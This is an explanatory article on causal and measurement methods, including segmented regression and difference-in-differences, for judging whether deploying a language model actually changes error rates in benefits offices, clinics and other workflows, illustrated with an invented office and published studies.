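# Measuring whether deploying a language model changes error rates in real workflows

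## What it means for a deployment to change an error rate

Large language models, programs that learn to read and write from large amounts of text, now draft letters, summarise files and suggest decisions in clinics and welfare offices. Many organisations that use them also count mistakes. If recorded errors fall after a model goes live, an operations manager needs to know whether the model caused the drop. This is partly a problem of cause and effect and partly a problem of measurement, because the count depends on the people doing the counting.

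A hypothetical benefits office has 12 teams, each of which decides 5,000 cases a month. Every month, reviewers check a random sample of 500 cases from each team. After month 12, six teams get a drafting assistant, a language model that reads the case file and proposes the text of a decision. The other six continue as before. In the teams that get the assistant, reviewers mark 8.0% of the checked cases as wrong in month 12 and 6.0% in month 24.

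Real offices work in much the same way. In the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food, states draw a random sample of households each month. Auditors then reopen each household's file, interview the household again and collect new information (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*). They count a payment as an error only if it differs from the correct amount by more than a tolerance, which was $56 in fiscal year 2024. SNAP's headline error rate is a share of dollars, while the invented office counts cases. From October 2027, a state with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of its own benefit costs, starting at 5%.

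### Three error rates

The manager's question conflates three error rates. The model's test error rate is the share of questions with known answers that the model gets wrong when it works alone. The workflow error rate, which is the one that affects claimants, is the share of finished work items that are wrong after both people and software have worked on them. The recorded error rate, which the manager sees on the screen, is the share of checked items that reviewers mark as wrong under the definition of an error in use at the time.

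A more accurate model need not make its users much more accurate. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 multiple-choice questions each on SNAP rules. The 31 who worked unaided got 49% right on average. The other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion beside each question, and the researchers fixed in advance how many of those suggestions were correct. Caseworkers averaged 73% with a chatbot that was 80–93% accurate and 76% with one that was 96–100% accurate. Removing most of the chatbot's remaining errors therefore improved the caseworkers' average by only three percentage points. Even caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions scored just 65% on the hard questions.

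Besides ignoring good advice, the caseworkers followed bad advice. On the questions that allowed a comparison, an incorrect suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 points, from 38% for unaided caseworkers. The caseworkers' impressions of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy. Gosciak and colleagues think the study may overstate the benefits because the caseworkers answered test questions and did not have to prompt the chatbot.

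Some errors are also unlikely to appear in any test of the model. If an applicant never mentions a second job, the payment will be wrong even if the model reads every document in the file perfectly. In his simulation of AI-assisted review, Chohlas-Wood assumes that the model cannot flag income if the file contains no evidence of it.

The workflow error rate can also change when the model's test score does not. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, gave about half its clinicians a tool that checks their notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it, as judged by independent physicians. The gap widened after an induction period, once Penda began actively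 encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Penda also revised the tool during the induction, so encouragement may not explain all of the change. But neither encouragement nor better-timed alerts would affect the benchmark score of the underlying model, GPT-4o.

Those percentages are differences in recorded error rates, and they depend on who recorded the errors. When a different language model, GPT-4.1, graded visits from the Penda study, the measured reduction in treatment errors was 22%, compared with 13% from the physicians' grades.

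A recorded error rate can change even if the work doesn't, as may have happened in SNAP, the US food assistance program. In 2015, the US Department of Agriculture's Office of Inspector General (USDA OIG) published an audit of quality control in eight states. Seven of them had hired outside consultants, who worked mainly with the staff who review cases rather than the staff who decide them. The consultants taught reviewers who found an error to keep looking until they found something to offset it, such as extra pay slips or expenses the household had never reported. Reported error rates in the seven states fell by an average of 55% from the year before the hiring to the year after. Wisconsin's fell from 7.38% to 1.11%.

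The auditors attributed the fall primarily to the consultants. The agency that runs SNAP objected that the auditors had not documented other possible causes, which is a fair objection to any comparison between years. The evidence for Wisconsin is firmer. The Department of Justice's *Wisconsin Department of Health Services Agrees to Pay Nearly $7 Million* describes a later settlement in which the state's health department admitted to several biased review practices, including giving error cases extra scrutiny in order to overturn them. According to the Department of Justice, these practices "improperly decreased" the state's reported rate. USDA found data quality problems in 42 of 53 state agencies and could not calculate a national error rate for fiscal year 2015, according to its *SNAP Payment Error Rates*.

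### From real errors to recorded ones

An identity ties the recorded error rate to the workflow error rate, here called the true rate:

recorded rate = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × share of correct items wrongly marked as errors

The catch rate is the share of real errors that checking finds, so the first product counts the real errors that reach the record. The second product counts false alarms, which are cases that a caseworker decided correctly but a reviewer marked as errors. Because the invented office chooses which cases to check at random, the true error rate among them should match the rate among all cases, apart from chance variation.

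If reviewers check 1,000 cases, 100 of which are wrong, and catch 80% of the errors, they find 80. If they also mark 2% of the 900 correct cases as errors, that adds 18, and the recorded error rate is 9.8%. This is close to the true rate of 10% only because the 20 errors they missed and the 18 correct cases they marked as errors nearly cancel.

If the work improves until only 50 cases in 1,000 are wrong, the same reviewers find 40 real errors and add 19 false ones, so the recorded error rate is 5.9%. The true rate has fallen by 5 points, but the recorded rate has fallen by only 3.9. As long as the reviewers' catch rate and false-alarm share stay constant, the change in the recorded rate equals the true change multiplied by (catch rate − false-alarm share), which here is 0.78. Imperfect reviewers therefore make a real improvement look smaller, but they don't create the appearance of one unless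 their catch rate or false-alarm share changes. If they start catching fewer errors, for example, the recorded rate can fall even when the true rate stays the same.

Medical testing uses the same arithmetic, with the catch rate under the name of sensitivity. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen turned the identity round to recover the true rate:

true rate = (recorded rate − false-alarm share) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm share)

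Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction where a language model does the grading, and warn that reported improvements may come from the grader's errors. The correction requires a set of cases with independently established right answers, since the catch rate and the false-alarm share cannot be calculated from the record alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also states the condition that the denominator must not be zero. It is zero when reviewers mark right and wrong cases as errors equally often, because their marks then carry no information about which cases are wrong.

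### The rate without the model

Suppose the reviewers are perfect. The manager still cannot read the assistant's effect off the two figures, because the effect is not the difference between month 12 and month 24. It is the difference between two versions of month 24:

causal effect = observed rate − counterfactual rate

The counterfactual is what the error rate would have been in the same place and period without the model. In the invented office, the observed rate is 6.0%. If the six teams would have stayed at 8.0% without the assistant, its effect is −2.0 percentage points. If they would have reached 6.0% anyway, it had no effect. If they would have reached 5.0%, the assistant raised the error rate by one point, even though the observed rate fell steadily that year.

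The six teams had the assistant in month 24, so the counterfactual, their error rate that month without it, must be estimated from other data, such as the same teams' earlier months or the six teams that carried on as before. The British government's guidance *Quality in policy impact evaluation (QPIE)* says a good counterfactual should be "subject to the same influences" as the group under study, apart from the policy itself. By that standard, month 12 is a poor substitute for month 24 without the assistant, and the guidance ranks plain before-and-after designs among the weakest for attributing a change. A companion document, *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, treats technical benchmarking as separate from impact evaluation and advises departments to record, before introducing the AI, exactly what business as usual consists of.

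A trial in Colorado shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a model that drafts follow-up questions for people claiming unemployment insurance. Quality reviewers compared pairs of drafts without knowing who or what had written them. Across only 90 comparisons, they preferred the model's draft in 54% and the one the agency had actually sent in 31%.

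The trial also had eight adjudicators (the officials who decide claims) alternate between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. Reviewers showed no clear preference between the two sets of drafts, and the tool saved an average of four seconds. Reviewers also preferred the drafts written without the tool during the trial to the historical ones, by 56% to 26%, so the historical drafts were a bad guide to what these adjudicators would have written unaided. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the participants may have been unusually expert, had no backlog pressing on them, or taken more care because they were in a trial. These comparisons measured which drafts reviewers preferred, and comparing rates of wrong decisions might have given a different result.

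### Chance, and cases that move together

The invented office checks a random 3,000 of the six teams' 30,000 cases each month, and a different 3,000 would have given a slightly different rate. A 95% confidence interval accounts for this variation. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The interval is about 7.0% to 9.0% for month 12, about 5.2% to 6.8% for month 24, and 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points for the fall between them. These intervals account only for sampling variation, so if reviewers missed more errors in month 24, even a narrow interval would be centered on the wrong rate.

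That calculation also treats the 3,000 cases as independent, but they are not. Cases handled by the same person or team share a supervisor, local habits and perhaps a misreading of some rule, so they tend to go wrong together. Statisticians call this clustering. With 500 checked cases per team, it multiplies the variance by 1 + 499 × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two cases from the same team in the same month. If temporary problems that month produce a ρ of 0.002, the variance doubles and the interval for the fall widens to between 0.2 and 3.8 points. If ρ is 0.01, the interval includes zero. The remedy is to calculate uncertainty from the number of teams or people as well as the number of cases. Magesh and colleagues did this in Colorado, where 788 drafts came from eight adjudicators.

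### What else could have produced the fall

Apart from chance and the assistant itself, the invented office's manager has several candidates to consider:

- The six teams' error rate was already falling before month 12 and would have gone on falling.
- Something else reached the office in the second year, such as new training or an easier run of claims. Real agencies rarely change one thing at a time: Chohlas-Wood lists staff training, clearer instructions for applicants and new eligibility systems among the states' current efforts.
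- Managers had a reason for choosing those six teams, and the reason (a bad year, say, or a keen team leader) would have led to improvement anyway.
- The office changed what counts as an error.
- Different people did the reviewing in month 24, or the same people had become more lenient.
- The assistant writes fluent, orderly decisions, and reviewers find it harder to spot what is wrong with them.
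- Caseworkers used the assistant only on simple cases, or the hard cases went somewhere else.

Several causes can affect a measured error rate at once, sometimes in opposite directions. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) followed an AI system that conducts job interviews and found that its raw scores levelled off when a stricter reviewer joined. After adjusting for the reviewers, they found that its performance had improved throughout.

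## Projecting one series forward: interrupted time series

Errors in the six teams may already have been falling before the assistant was deployed. An interrupted time series allows for this. The analyst fits a line to the error rates from the months before deployment, extends it past the deployment date and compares the extension with the error rates observed afterwards. The extended line estimates the counterfactual. Because the design needs no untreated teams, it suits an organisation that switches a tool on for everyone at once.

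Analysts usually fit both periods in a single equation, known as a segmented regression:

Y(t) = b0 + b1·t + b2·D(t) + b3·(t − T)·D(t) + error

Here Y(t) is the recorded error rate in month t, T is the deployment date, and D(t) is 0 before deployment and 1 afterwards. The coefficients have these meanings:

- b0 is the starting level, where the line stands at month 0.
- b1 is the earlier trend, the change per month before deployment.
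- b2 is the jump at deployment.
- b3 is the change of slope, or how much the monthly trend after deployment differs from the earlier one.

The counterfactual is b0 + b1·t, and the estimated effect in any later month is b2 + b3·(t − T).

Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) explain the method step by step in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, but they originally gave the last term as b3·t·D(t). Their 2020 corrigendum replaced t with t − T, which changes the meaning of b2. Suppose the error rate drops by 0.2 points at launch in month 12 and then falls by an extra 0.05 points a month. The corrected equation gives b2 = −0.2, the change at launch. The original equation fits the same lines but gives b2 = +0.4, which looks like a rise at launch but is actually the gap between the two lines when both are extended back to month 0.

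### From −2.0 points to −0.8

In the invented office, the six teams' recorded error rate was falling by 0.1 points a month before the assistant arrived, and it stood at 8.0% in month 12. Another 12 months at that pace would have brought it to 6.8%:

expected rate in month 24 = 8.0 − (12 × 0.1) = 6.8%

estimated effect = 6.0 − 6.8 = −0.8 percentage points

A manager who attributes the whole 2.0-point fall to the assistant credits it with 1.2 points of improvement that was already under way.

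The −0.8 points at month 24 could be a single drop at launch or could have built up gradually, for example from a drop of 0.2 points at launch and a further 0.05 each month. If the pattern continued to month 36, the effect would still be −0.8 points in the first case but −1.4 in the second.

A trend can also hide an improvement. In September 2025, Tencent gave users of its big data platform a language-model assistant. The platform was gaining users, and support tickets in 2025 were about 24.1% above the 2024 total. After allowing for that growth, *SiriusHelper* (2026) estimates a reduction in tickets of around 20.8%. Tickets are requests for help, so their number is weak evidence of how often the work is wrong.

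### How much data a projection needs

Twelve months of earlier data is a short base for projecting 12 months ahead. With 3,000 checked cases a month, sampling variation alone puts the 95% confidence interval for the −0.8-point estimate at about −2.4 to +0.8 points, so the hypothetical office cannot tell whether the assistant helped. Most of that uncertainty comes from the slope, because a small error in the estimated monthly trend grows with each month projected. If the office had 36 earlier months that followed the same straight line, the interval would narrow to about −1.5 to −0.1 points.

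Lopez Bernal and colleagues set no minimum number of time points. They warn that including older data can do harm if the trend has since changed, and they recommend plotting the series before fitting a model. Their worked example is Italy's 2005 ban on smoking in public places, with 59 months of data and 600 to 1,100 hospital admissions for acute coronary events a month. They estimated that the ban reduced admissions by 11%.

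The interval also depends on the form of effect the analyst assumes. Suppose the invented office's data show a drop of 0.8 points at launch and no change of slope. An analyst who allows for both a jump and a new slope gets the wide interval above. With the same data, one who allows only a jump gets about −1.6 to 0 points. An analyst who chooses the form after seeing the results can pick the more impressive one or mistake random variation for an effect, so Lopez Bernal and colleagues want the form chosen beforehand, based on knowledge of how the intervention works. The smoking study assumed an immediate jump because earlier evidence suggested that the acute heart risks of passive smoking disappear quickly. For a drafting assistant that caseworkers must learn to use, a gradual change may be more plausible.

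Seasonal patterns, such as harder claims every winter, are also difficult to adjust for in the invented office, because it has each calendar month only once before launch and once after. If the regression gives each calendar month its own term, every year-on-year difference combines 12 months of trend with the assistant's effect, and the data can't be used to split the −2.0 into −1.2 and −0.8. A second year of data from before launch would solve this. A smooth yearly curve needs fewer terms than 12 separate months, but it works only if the real seasonal pattern is smooth.

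Neighbouring months also tend to resemble each other (autocorrelation). A team that misreads a new rule in March will probably still be misreading it in April, so 12 months of data hold less information than 12 independent measurements. If the correlation between one month's deviation from the line and the next month's is 0.3, and it fades steadily after that, the variance of a long-run average is nearly double what the usual formula gives. Ordinary regression ignores this correlation, so its intervals are too narrow. Analysts can check whether the gaps between the data and the fitted line are correlated, and use standard errors that allow for it. According to Lopez Bernal and colleagues, adjusting for seasons often removes most of the problem in health data.

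A straight line is reasonable for the invented office's overall error rate, which is based on roughly 200 recorded errors a month, but it works badly for rare, serious errors. If reviewers find an average of three dangerous mistakes a month, chance alone will produce some months with none and others with six, and a falling line will eventually predict fewer than zero. Poisson regression, a method for counts, avoids negative predictions but assumes that a count's variance equals its mean. Real counts usually vary more than that (over-dispersion), so the analyst has to widen the intervals.

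People are still learning the tool in the weeks just after launch, as during the induction at Penda Health's clinics, so those weeks don't fully belong to either the "before" or the "after" period. Analysts can model this phase-in as a gradual change or leave it out. *Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe*, a study of software that drafts notes for pediatric providers, omitted the reporting period in which each provider started using it. Before seeing the results, analysts should also decide how much to leave out.

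### What else changed at launch

The central assumption is that nothing else affecting errors changed at the deployment date. If the invented office had trained all six teams in the week it launched the assistant, D(t) would represent both changes, and b2 would measure their combined effect however many months of data the office collected. b2 would also include the effect of a new definition of an error that took effect that week. If the training had come four months earlier, the analyst could have given it a separate term.

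Training alone may produce a jump. *Health worker training and day-1 feeding prescriptions* describes two Kenyan hospitals that trained health workers to prescribe first-day feeds for newborns of very low birth weight. The share of correct prescriptions appeared to rise right after the training and level off from about the second month, although none of the changes was statistically significant. If the hospitals had launched an AI tool on the same day, they could easily have attributed that pattern to the tool.

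Changes in staffing can shift a rate on their own. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Constraint-Optimization Scheduler to Optimize On-Call Schedule Equity* followed a pediatric residency program that began assigning night calls with an optimiser, not a language model. Calls per resident per month rose by 0.49 at launch. The number of night shifts had barely changed, from 3,246 to 3,273, but the pool of on-call doctors had shrunk from 107 to 87. Similarly, if the invented office's least accurate caseworkers left in month 12, its error rate would fall even if the assistant had no effect.

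The mix of sites can change too, as illustrated by a study of surgical infections that did not involve a language model. *Long-term trends in surgical site infection after elective groin hernia repair* (Herranz Ulldemolins, Oriol Bermúdez and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17,531 operations at 16 hospitals in Catalonia. In 2018 the participating hospitals introduced a bundle of six preventive measures, including correctly timed antibiotics and skin disinfection. Among matched patients, the infection rate fell from 1.47% before the bundle to 1.07% afterwards (odds ratio 0.72, 95% interval 0.52 to 1.00).

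Only six of the 16 hospitals contributed operations to both periods, though. When the researchers compared each of those six with itself, the odds ratio was 0.97, almost no change. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from changes in which hospitals were reporting. The interval for those six hospitals is 0.68 to 1.39, so a modest real benefit is still possible.

With language models, the tool itself may change after launch. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026), an industrial study of software defects, started with OpenAI's GPT-4o in early 2025 and later switched to Claude Sonnet, always using the latest version. The researchers noticed no major differences in quality between the Claude versions, but they report this as an impression rather than a measured error rate. In a deployment like theirs, the tool changes on several dates. Unless the analyst logs each update and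 gives the large ones their own terms in the regression, b3 will combine the effects of the users' learning and the developer's improvements.

Outside events can also disrupt the series long after launch. In *Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis*, Giglio, Macias-Fassio and colleagues (2026) studied a conventional predictive model, not a language model, that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, at a hospital in Palma, Spain. The average cost of an admission was €26,517 before launch and €24,630 after it, but costs had already been falling by €129 a quarter. Relative to that trend, costs dropped by €1,550 at launch, with an interval from a €3,125 fall to a €24 rise, and the trend itself did not clearly change.

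Within a year COVID-19 arrived and costs jumped by €5,128. After the pandemic they fell steeply. The fall could reflect fuller use of the tool or a hospital returning to normal, and Giglio and colleagues accept that their data cannot cleanly separate the two. They also report a 26% cut in costs from a different regression, in which costs for otherwise similar patients rise by 4.7% a year. The tool appears more valuable if costs would have risen without it than if they would have fallen.

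### Checking the assumption

One check is to track a control outcome, which the model should not affect but most rival explanations would. Suppose caseworkers in the invented office type in claimants' bank details without the assistant, and the same reviewers check those entries. If mistakes in bank details also drop after month 12, easier claims, better training or more lenient reviewers become more likely explanations. The check is imperfect because an assistant that saves time might let caseworkers type more carefully. The six untreated teams offer a broader comparison.

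Another check is to run the analysis on a placebo date, when nothing happened, using only data from before the real launch. A clear "effect" on that date suggests that the series jumps around by itself. Herranz Ulldemolins and colleagues found nothing unusual at a placebo date in 2012, but a statistically significant jump at one in 2014 (p = 0.013), four years before the bundle existed. The hospitals recorded only three or four infections a quarter between them, so a false alarm is not very surprising. The invented office could try month 6 as a placebo date, but with six months on either side it would detect only a very large jump.

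Removing the tool creates a second interruption, so the analyst adds another jump and change of slope at the removal date. If the tool was keeping errors down, they should rise again once it is gone, and any rival explanation would have to account for both changes. Errors may not return to their original level, since people can learn from the tool or lose practice while relying on it.

From March 2022 to December 2023, anesthesiologists at a University of California, Los Angeles, medical centre could see a list of surgical inpatients whom a model had flagged as at high risk of death. The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and not a language model. Wingert, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, found no significant change in deaths when the list was introduced or when it was removed. But doctors seem to have made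 little use of it, intervening in only 35 of the 260 cases covered by survey responses. The result could therefore mean either that the list was unhelpful or that too few doctors acted on it.

Italy's data protection authority carried out a much larger withdrawal when it blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, citing privacy concerns. It lifted the ban late that month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain, where ChatGPT remained available. They recorded whether each user produced any output each day, such as new code or a resolved issue. Their shortest comparison was between the Monday and Tuesday before the ban and the Monday and Tuesday after it.

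Among less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, the chance of producing anything on a given day rose by 2.4 percentage points, or about 10%. Their chance of having a proposed code change accepted, which the researchers treat as a sign of quality, rose by 1.0 point from a base of about 2.7%. Experienced users' overall output hardly changed, but over a window of four days on each side, they became 0.4 points less likely to close an issue, from a base of about 2%. Kreitmeir and Raschky think these users had relied on ChatGPT mainly for debugging.

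Kreitmeir and Raschky also tested two control outcomes for which programmers do not use ChatGPT, creating wiki pages and making a project public, and concluded that seasonal causes were unlikely to explain the results. The withdrawal was only partial. Italian searches for virtual private networks, which can get around such a block, rose suddenly, as did use of the anonymity network Tor, so they regard their estimates as a lower bound. Activity and accepted code are only indirect signs of quality, and the effect on less experienced users shrank within days. The study supports the idea that a withdrawal can reveal an effect more strongly than it supports the claim that today's far stronger models slow novices down.

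### Error series from language-model deployments

A brief search of medical papers and preprints found no interrupted time series with a language model as the main intervention and errors as the outcome. The scribe study used a similar method, but its time series tracked how providers used the records system.

*Real-Time Medical Record Quality Control System (MRQCS)* (Zhu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) fits a segmented regression to 84 months of checks on patient records at a Beijing hospital, with breakpoints for three stages of a new checking system. The outcome is suitable and the series is long, but the system works mainly by fixed rules and clinicians have to call up its language model by hand, so the results cannot isolate the language model's effect. The share of records with a defect rose after the first launch, and Zhu and colleagues believe this was mostly because the system found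 more of the defects. The share with a high-risk defect began to fall after the second stage, in July 2023. Remaining defects dropped in May 2025, when the hospital began to block completion of records with certain faults.

Amazon Pharmacy tested a small language model that helps technicians write the directions on prescriptions. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports 33% fewer near misses after the switch from an older automated system (95% interval 26% to 40%). Near misses are errors that pharmacists catch before the medicine reaches a patient. The researchers acknowledge the limits of this before-and-after comparison, which does not show whether near misses were already declining.

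The largest reported fall comes from a radiology department in Wuhan, China. In *RadCLARE*, Pan, Lou and colleagues (2025) built a checker on BERT, a small early language model, to alert radiologists to errors such as misspellings or confusing left and right. The share of reports containing an error fell from 4.19% of 571,264 in the year before launch to 0.85% of 873,030 in the 16 months after. The researchers ran a regression on the monthly rates, adjusting for the number of reports and the mix of scans, but they included no time trend and had no control group, so they cannot say how much of the fall would have happened anyway. Some radiologists said the alerts had made them more careful, so errors might have stayed low for a while even if the hospital had switched the checker off.

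RadCLARE appears to have counted the errors, since the team could not review all the reports by hand. Two experts who read 1,000 of the earlier reports found 506 errors. That is hard to reconcile with a rate of 4.19%, unless the 1,000 reports were unusually bad or the automated count missed most errors.

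## Adding a comparison group: difference-in-differences

Six teams in the invented office never received the assistant, and the trend projection didn't use their data. Their recorded error rate also fell. Difference-in-differences uses that fall as an estimate of how much the rate in the other six teams would have fallen without the assistant.

| | Month 12 | Month 24 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
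| Six teams with the assistant | 8.0% | 6.0% | −2.0 points |
| Six teams without it | 8.4% | 7.2% | −1.2 points |

estimate = (6.0 − 8.0) − (7.2 − 8.4) = −0.8 percentage points

The implied counterfactual is 8.0 − 1.2 = 6.8%, the same figure the trend projection gave. The agreement is somewhat reassuring because the trend projection assumes that an old trend would have continued, while difference-in-differences assumes that both groups' error rates would have changed by the same amount. But both methods use the assisted teams' rates, so an unlucky sample in month 24 would distort both estimates.

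A manager who compared only the two month-24 rates would get −1.2 points, although 0.4 points already separated the groups before launch. Subtracting each group's starting rate removes lasting differences like that one. Subtracting the comparison teams' change removes influences that affect both groups equally, such as an easier run of claims, or training for all 12 teams in launch week. In general:

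estimate = effect of the model + (change the assisted teams would have had anyway − change in the comparison teams)

The estimate is right, apart from chance, when the part in brackets is zero.

The second group also adds noise, because the estimate now combines four sampled rates. With 3,000 reviewed cases behind each rate, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 0.96 points, and the 95% interval runs from −2.7 to +1.1. If each rate were a 12-month average, the standard error would be about 0.28 points, and an estimate of −0.8 would have an interval of −1.3 to −0.3. The estimate would then measure the average effect over the year, though, which would be only about 0.5 points if the effect had grown steadily from 0.2 at launch to 0.8 at month 24.

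Neither standard error allows for clustering. Comparing each team with itself removes permanent differences between teams, but not temporary ones. The correlation of 0.002 from the earlier example would raise the two standard errors to about 1.35 and 0.39, and problems that lasted several months would raise the second one further. Analysts usually calculate standard errors that allow for clustering, but Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025), in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*, warn that these tend to be too small when there are few units. With only 12 teams, one simple safeguard is to reduce the data to one number per team, its change, and compare the six from one group with the six from the other.

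### What the subtraction assumes

Parallel trends is the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the model. The groups may start at different levels. According to *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), other factors may influence who gets the treatment, as long as their effect on the average outcome is constant.

Managers often break this assumption by giving a new tool to the teams with the worst recent results. Some of those teams were just unlucky, and their error rates would have returned to normal without the tool. If bad luck had added 0.8 points to the six teams' rate in month 12, that return to normal would account for the whole estimate.

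The design also assumes no anticipation, meaning that the model has no effect before deployment. Suppose caseworkers in the six teams knew the assistant was coming and set aside their hardest cases in month 12, lowering that month's error rate. If the rate would otherwise have been 8.5%, the correct estimate is −1.3 points and the office has understated the benefit. Training before launch could have the same result by lowering the starting rate.

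The method also assumes that the model doesn't affect the comparison teams, an effect called spillover. Caseworkers without the assistant might copy well-worded paragraphs from colleagues who have it. If copying lowered the comparison teams' month-24 rate from 7.5% to 7.2%, a true effect of −1.1 points would appear as −0.8. If the assisted teams instead passed difficult claims to the six comparison teams, the comparison rate would rise and the estimate would overstate the assistant's benefit. Comparing teams in separate buildings reduces spillover, but their trends may also be less similar.

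Finally, the office must measure errors in the same way in both groups. Suppose the assisted teams have their own reviewers, who caught 80% of errors in month 12 but only 70% in month 24, perhaps because fluent drafts hide mistakes. The other teams' reviewers caught 80% in both months. Ignoring false alarms, the real error rate would have fallen from 10.0% to 8.6% in the assisted teams and from 10.5% to 9.0% in the others. These falls are almost equal, so the −0.8 points would come entirely from the assisted teams' reviewers catching a smaller share of errors.

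### Percentage points or proportions

Whether two trends are parallel depends on the scale. Suppose one group of teams has an error rate of 8% and another has 4%, and a clearer application form prevents a quarter of the errors in both. Nobody uses a model. The rates fall to 6% and 3%, and the calculation in percentage points gives

(6 − 8) − (3 − 4) = −1 point

If the first group had received a model that did nothing, the analyst would credit it with a one-point improvement. This false effect disappears on a proportional scale, because both groups' error rates fell by a quarter. The proportional scale fails when, for example, a confusing new rule adds one wrong decision per 100 cases in both groups, because the trends are then parallel in points but not in proportions.

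Whether we assume equal percentage-point changes or equal proportional changes hardly matters in the invented office, because its two groups start close together. The comparison teams' rate fell by a seventh. Applying the same proportional fall to 8.0% gives a counterfactual of 6.86% and an estimate of −0.86 points, compared with −0.8 using percentage-point changes. Abadie and colleagues make the same general point about groups with similar starting levels.

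Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, worked out when the assumption holds on every scale. Essentially, either the treatment is as good as random, or the distribution of outcomes in each group would be stable over time without the treatment, or the population is a mixture of people who meet the first condition and people who meet the second. They note that a yes-or-no outcome is a special case, because changing the two numbers used to score right and wrong decisions doesn't affect whether the assumption holds. The problem in the example of 8% and 4% remains, because outside influences could change a group's overall rate by points or by a proportion. The analyst has to judge which is more likely from what those influences are, preferably before seeing the results.

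### Checking the months before launch

An event-study plot repeats the calculation for every month against the same reference month, usually the last one before launch. In the invented office, the gap between the two groups is −0.4 points in month 12, the reference month, and −1.2 in month 24, so the plot shows −0.8 at month 24. If the rates in month 6 were 8.6% and 9.0%, the gap was also −0.4, and the plot shows zero at month 6. Points near zero before launch suggest that the two groups' error rates were changing by similar amounts. The points after launch show how the effect changes over time.

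That second use matters when an effect changes over time. Abadie and colleagues analysed American state laws that let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. They estimated an average effect of −0.22 divorces per 1,000 people a year, which they could not distinguish from zero. Plotting the effect over time showed that divorces rose by about 0.3 per 1,000 for the first seven years and eventually settled about 0.4 below where they would have been without the laws. An average could similarly hide the effect of a tool that causes mistakes while people learn it and prevents them later.

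The plot is a weaker check on parallel trends than it looks. Roth (2022) shows in *Pretest with Caution* that tests of earlier trends often miss differences large enough to matter. Suppose the invented office's assisted teams had already been improving by 0.067 points a month more than the others, for reasons unrelated to the assistant. If that continued, it would produce the entire −0.8 by month 24. With 3,000 cases per group per month, a test that fitted a line through the gap in all 12 earlier months would detect this difference in trends only about one time in five.

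Roth ran simulations based on 12 published economics papers to see how serious the problem is. He added to each simulation a steady difference in trends that the usual test would catch half the time. In the worst case, the resulting bias was larger than the effect the paper had reported, and a 95% interval contained the true value only 24% of the time.

Passing the test for parallel trends can go along with a more biased estimate, because the test and the estimate share data. If the assisted teams are improving faster than the others, the gap between the groups should shrink or widen steadily before launch. An unusually bad month 12 for the assisted teams may hide that trend and make the plot look flat. Every later month is measured against month 12, so the same bad month also exaggerates the improvement after launch. Studies that pass despite a real difference in trends tend to be the ones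 where chance has hidden the difference in this way.

Testing is still usually worthwhile. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* offers a useful measure of how much it helps.

In one set of simulations, this 2026 paper gave the treatment no effect but let the trends differ between the groups. Without screening, 72% of the simulated studies found an effect. Among those that passed the test of earlier trends, 25% found one, a large improvement but still five times the intended 5%.

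Abadie and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. If half of all studies have diverging trends and the test catches half of those, about a third of the studies that pass are still biased, down from a half. In their simulation, screening reduced the average bias of ordinary event-study estimates. Roth's warning is about the biased studies that pass, and a manager with a single rollout cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

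### Allowing for trends that are not quite parallel

An analyst can ask how far from parallel the trends would have to be to overturn the result, instead of asking whether they are exactly parallel. Rambachan and Roth (2023) do this in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* by limiting how much the difference in trends after launch can depart from the difference before it.

Suppose older records showed that the gap between the invented office's two groups moved by 0.3 points in the year before launch. If, apart from any effect of the model, the gap moved by no more than that in the following year, the effect lies between −1.1 and −0.5 points. If it could have moved twice as far, the effect lies between −1.4 and −0.2 points. The range reaches zero once the later movement could be about 2.7 times the earlier one. Readers can then argue about whether a movement of that size is plausible,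 which is easier than arguing about whether the trends were parallel.

That limit suits irregular disturbances. For slow, steady drifts, Rambachan and Roth instead limit how much the difference in trends can change from one period to the next. If the assisted teams' error rate had fallen 0.3 points relative to the others' in the year before launch, continuing that trend in a straight line would reduce the estimated effect from −0.8 to −0.5. Allowing the yearly drift to change by up to 0.2 points gives a range of −0.7 to −0.3. All these ranges leave out sampling error, which their method adds. In the invented office, sampling error would be larger than the ranges if the analyst used single months.

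Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2025), in *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences*, keep the preliminary test but change what follows it. The analyst decides in advance how large an earlier difference in trends is acceptable. If the difference exceeds that limit, the analyst reports no effect estimate. Otherwise, the analyst widens the confidence interval to account for the earlier difference and the uncertainty about it. When they reanalysed a reform of local government in Vietnam, two outcomes passed the test and a third, the presence of agricultural centres, did not.

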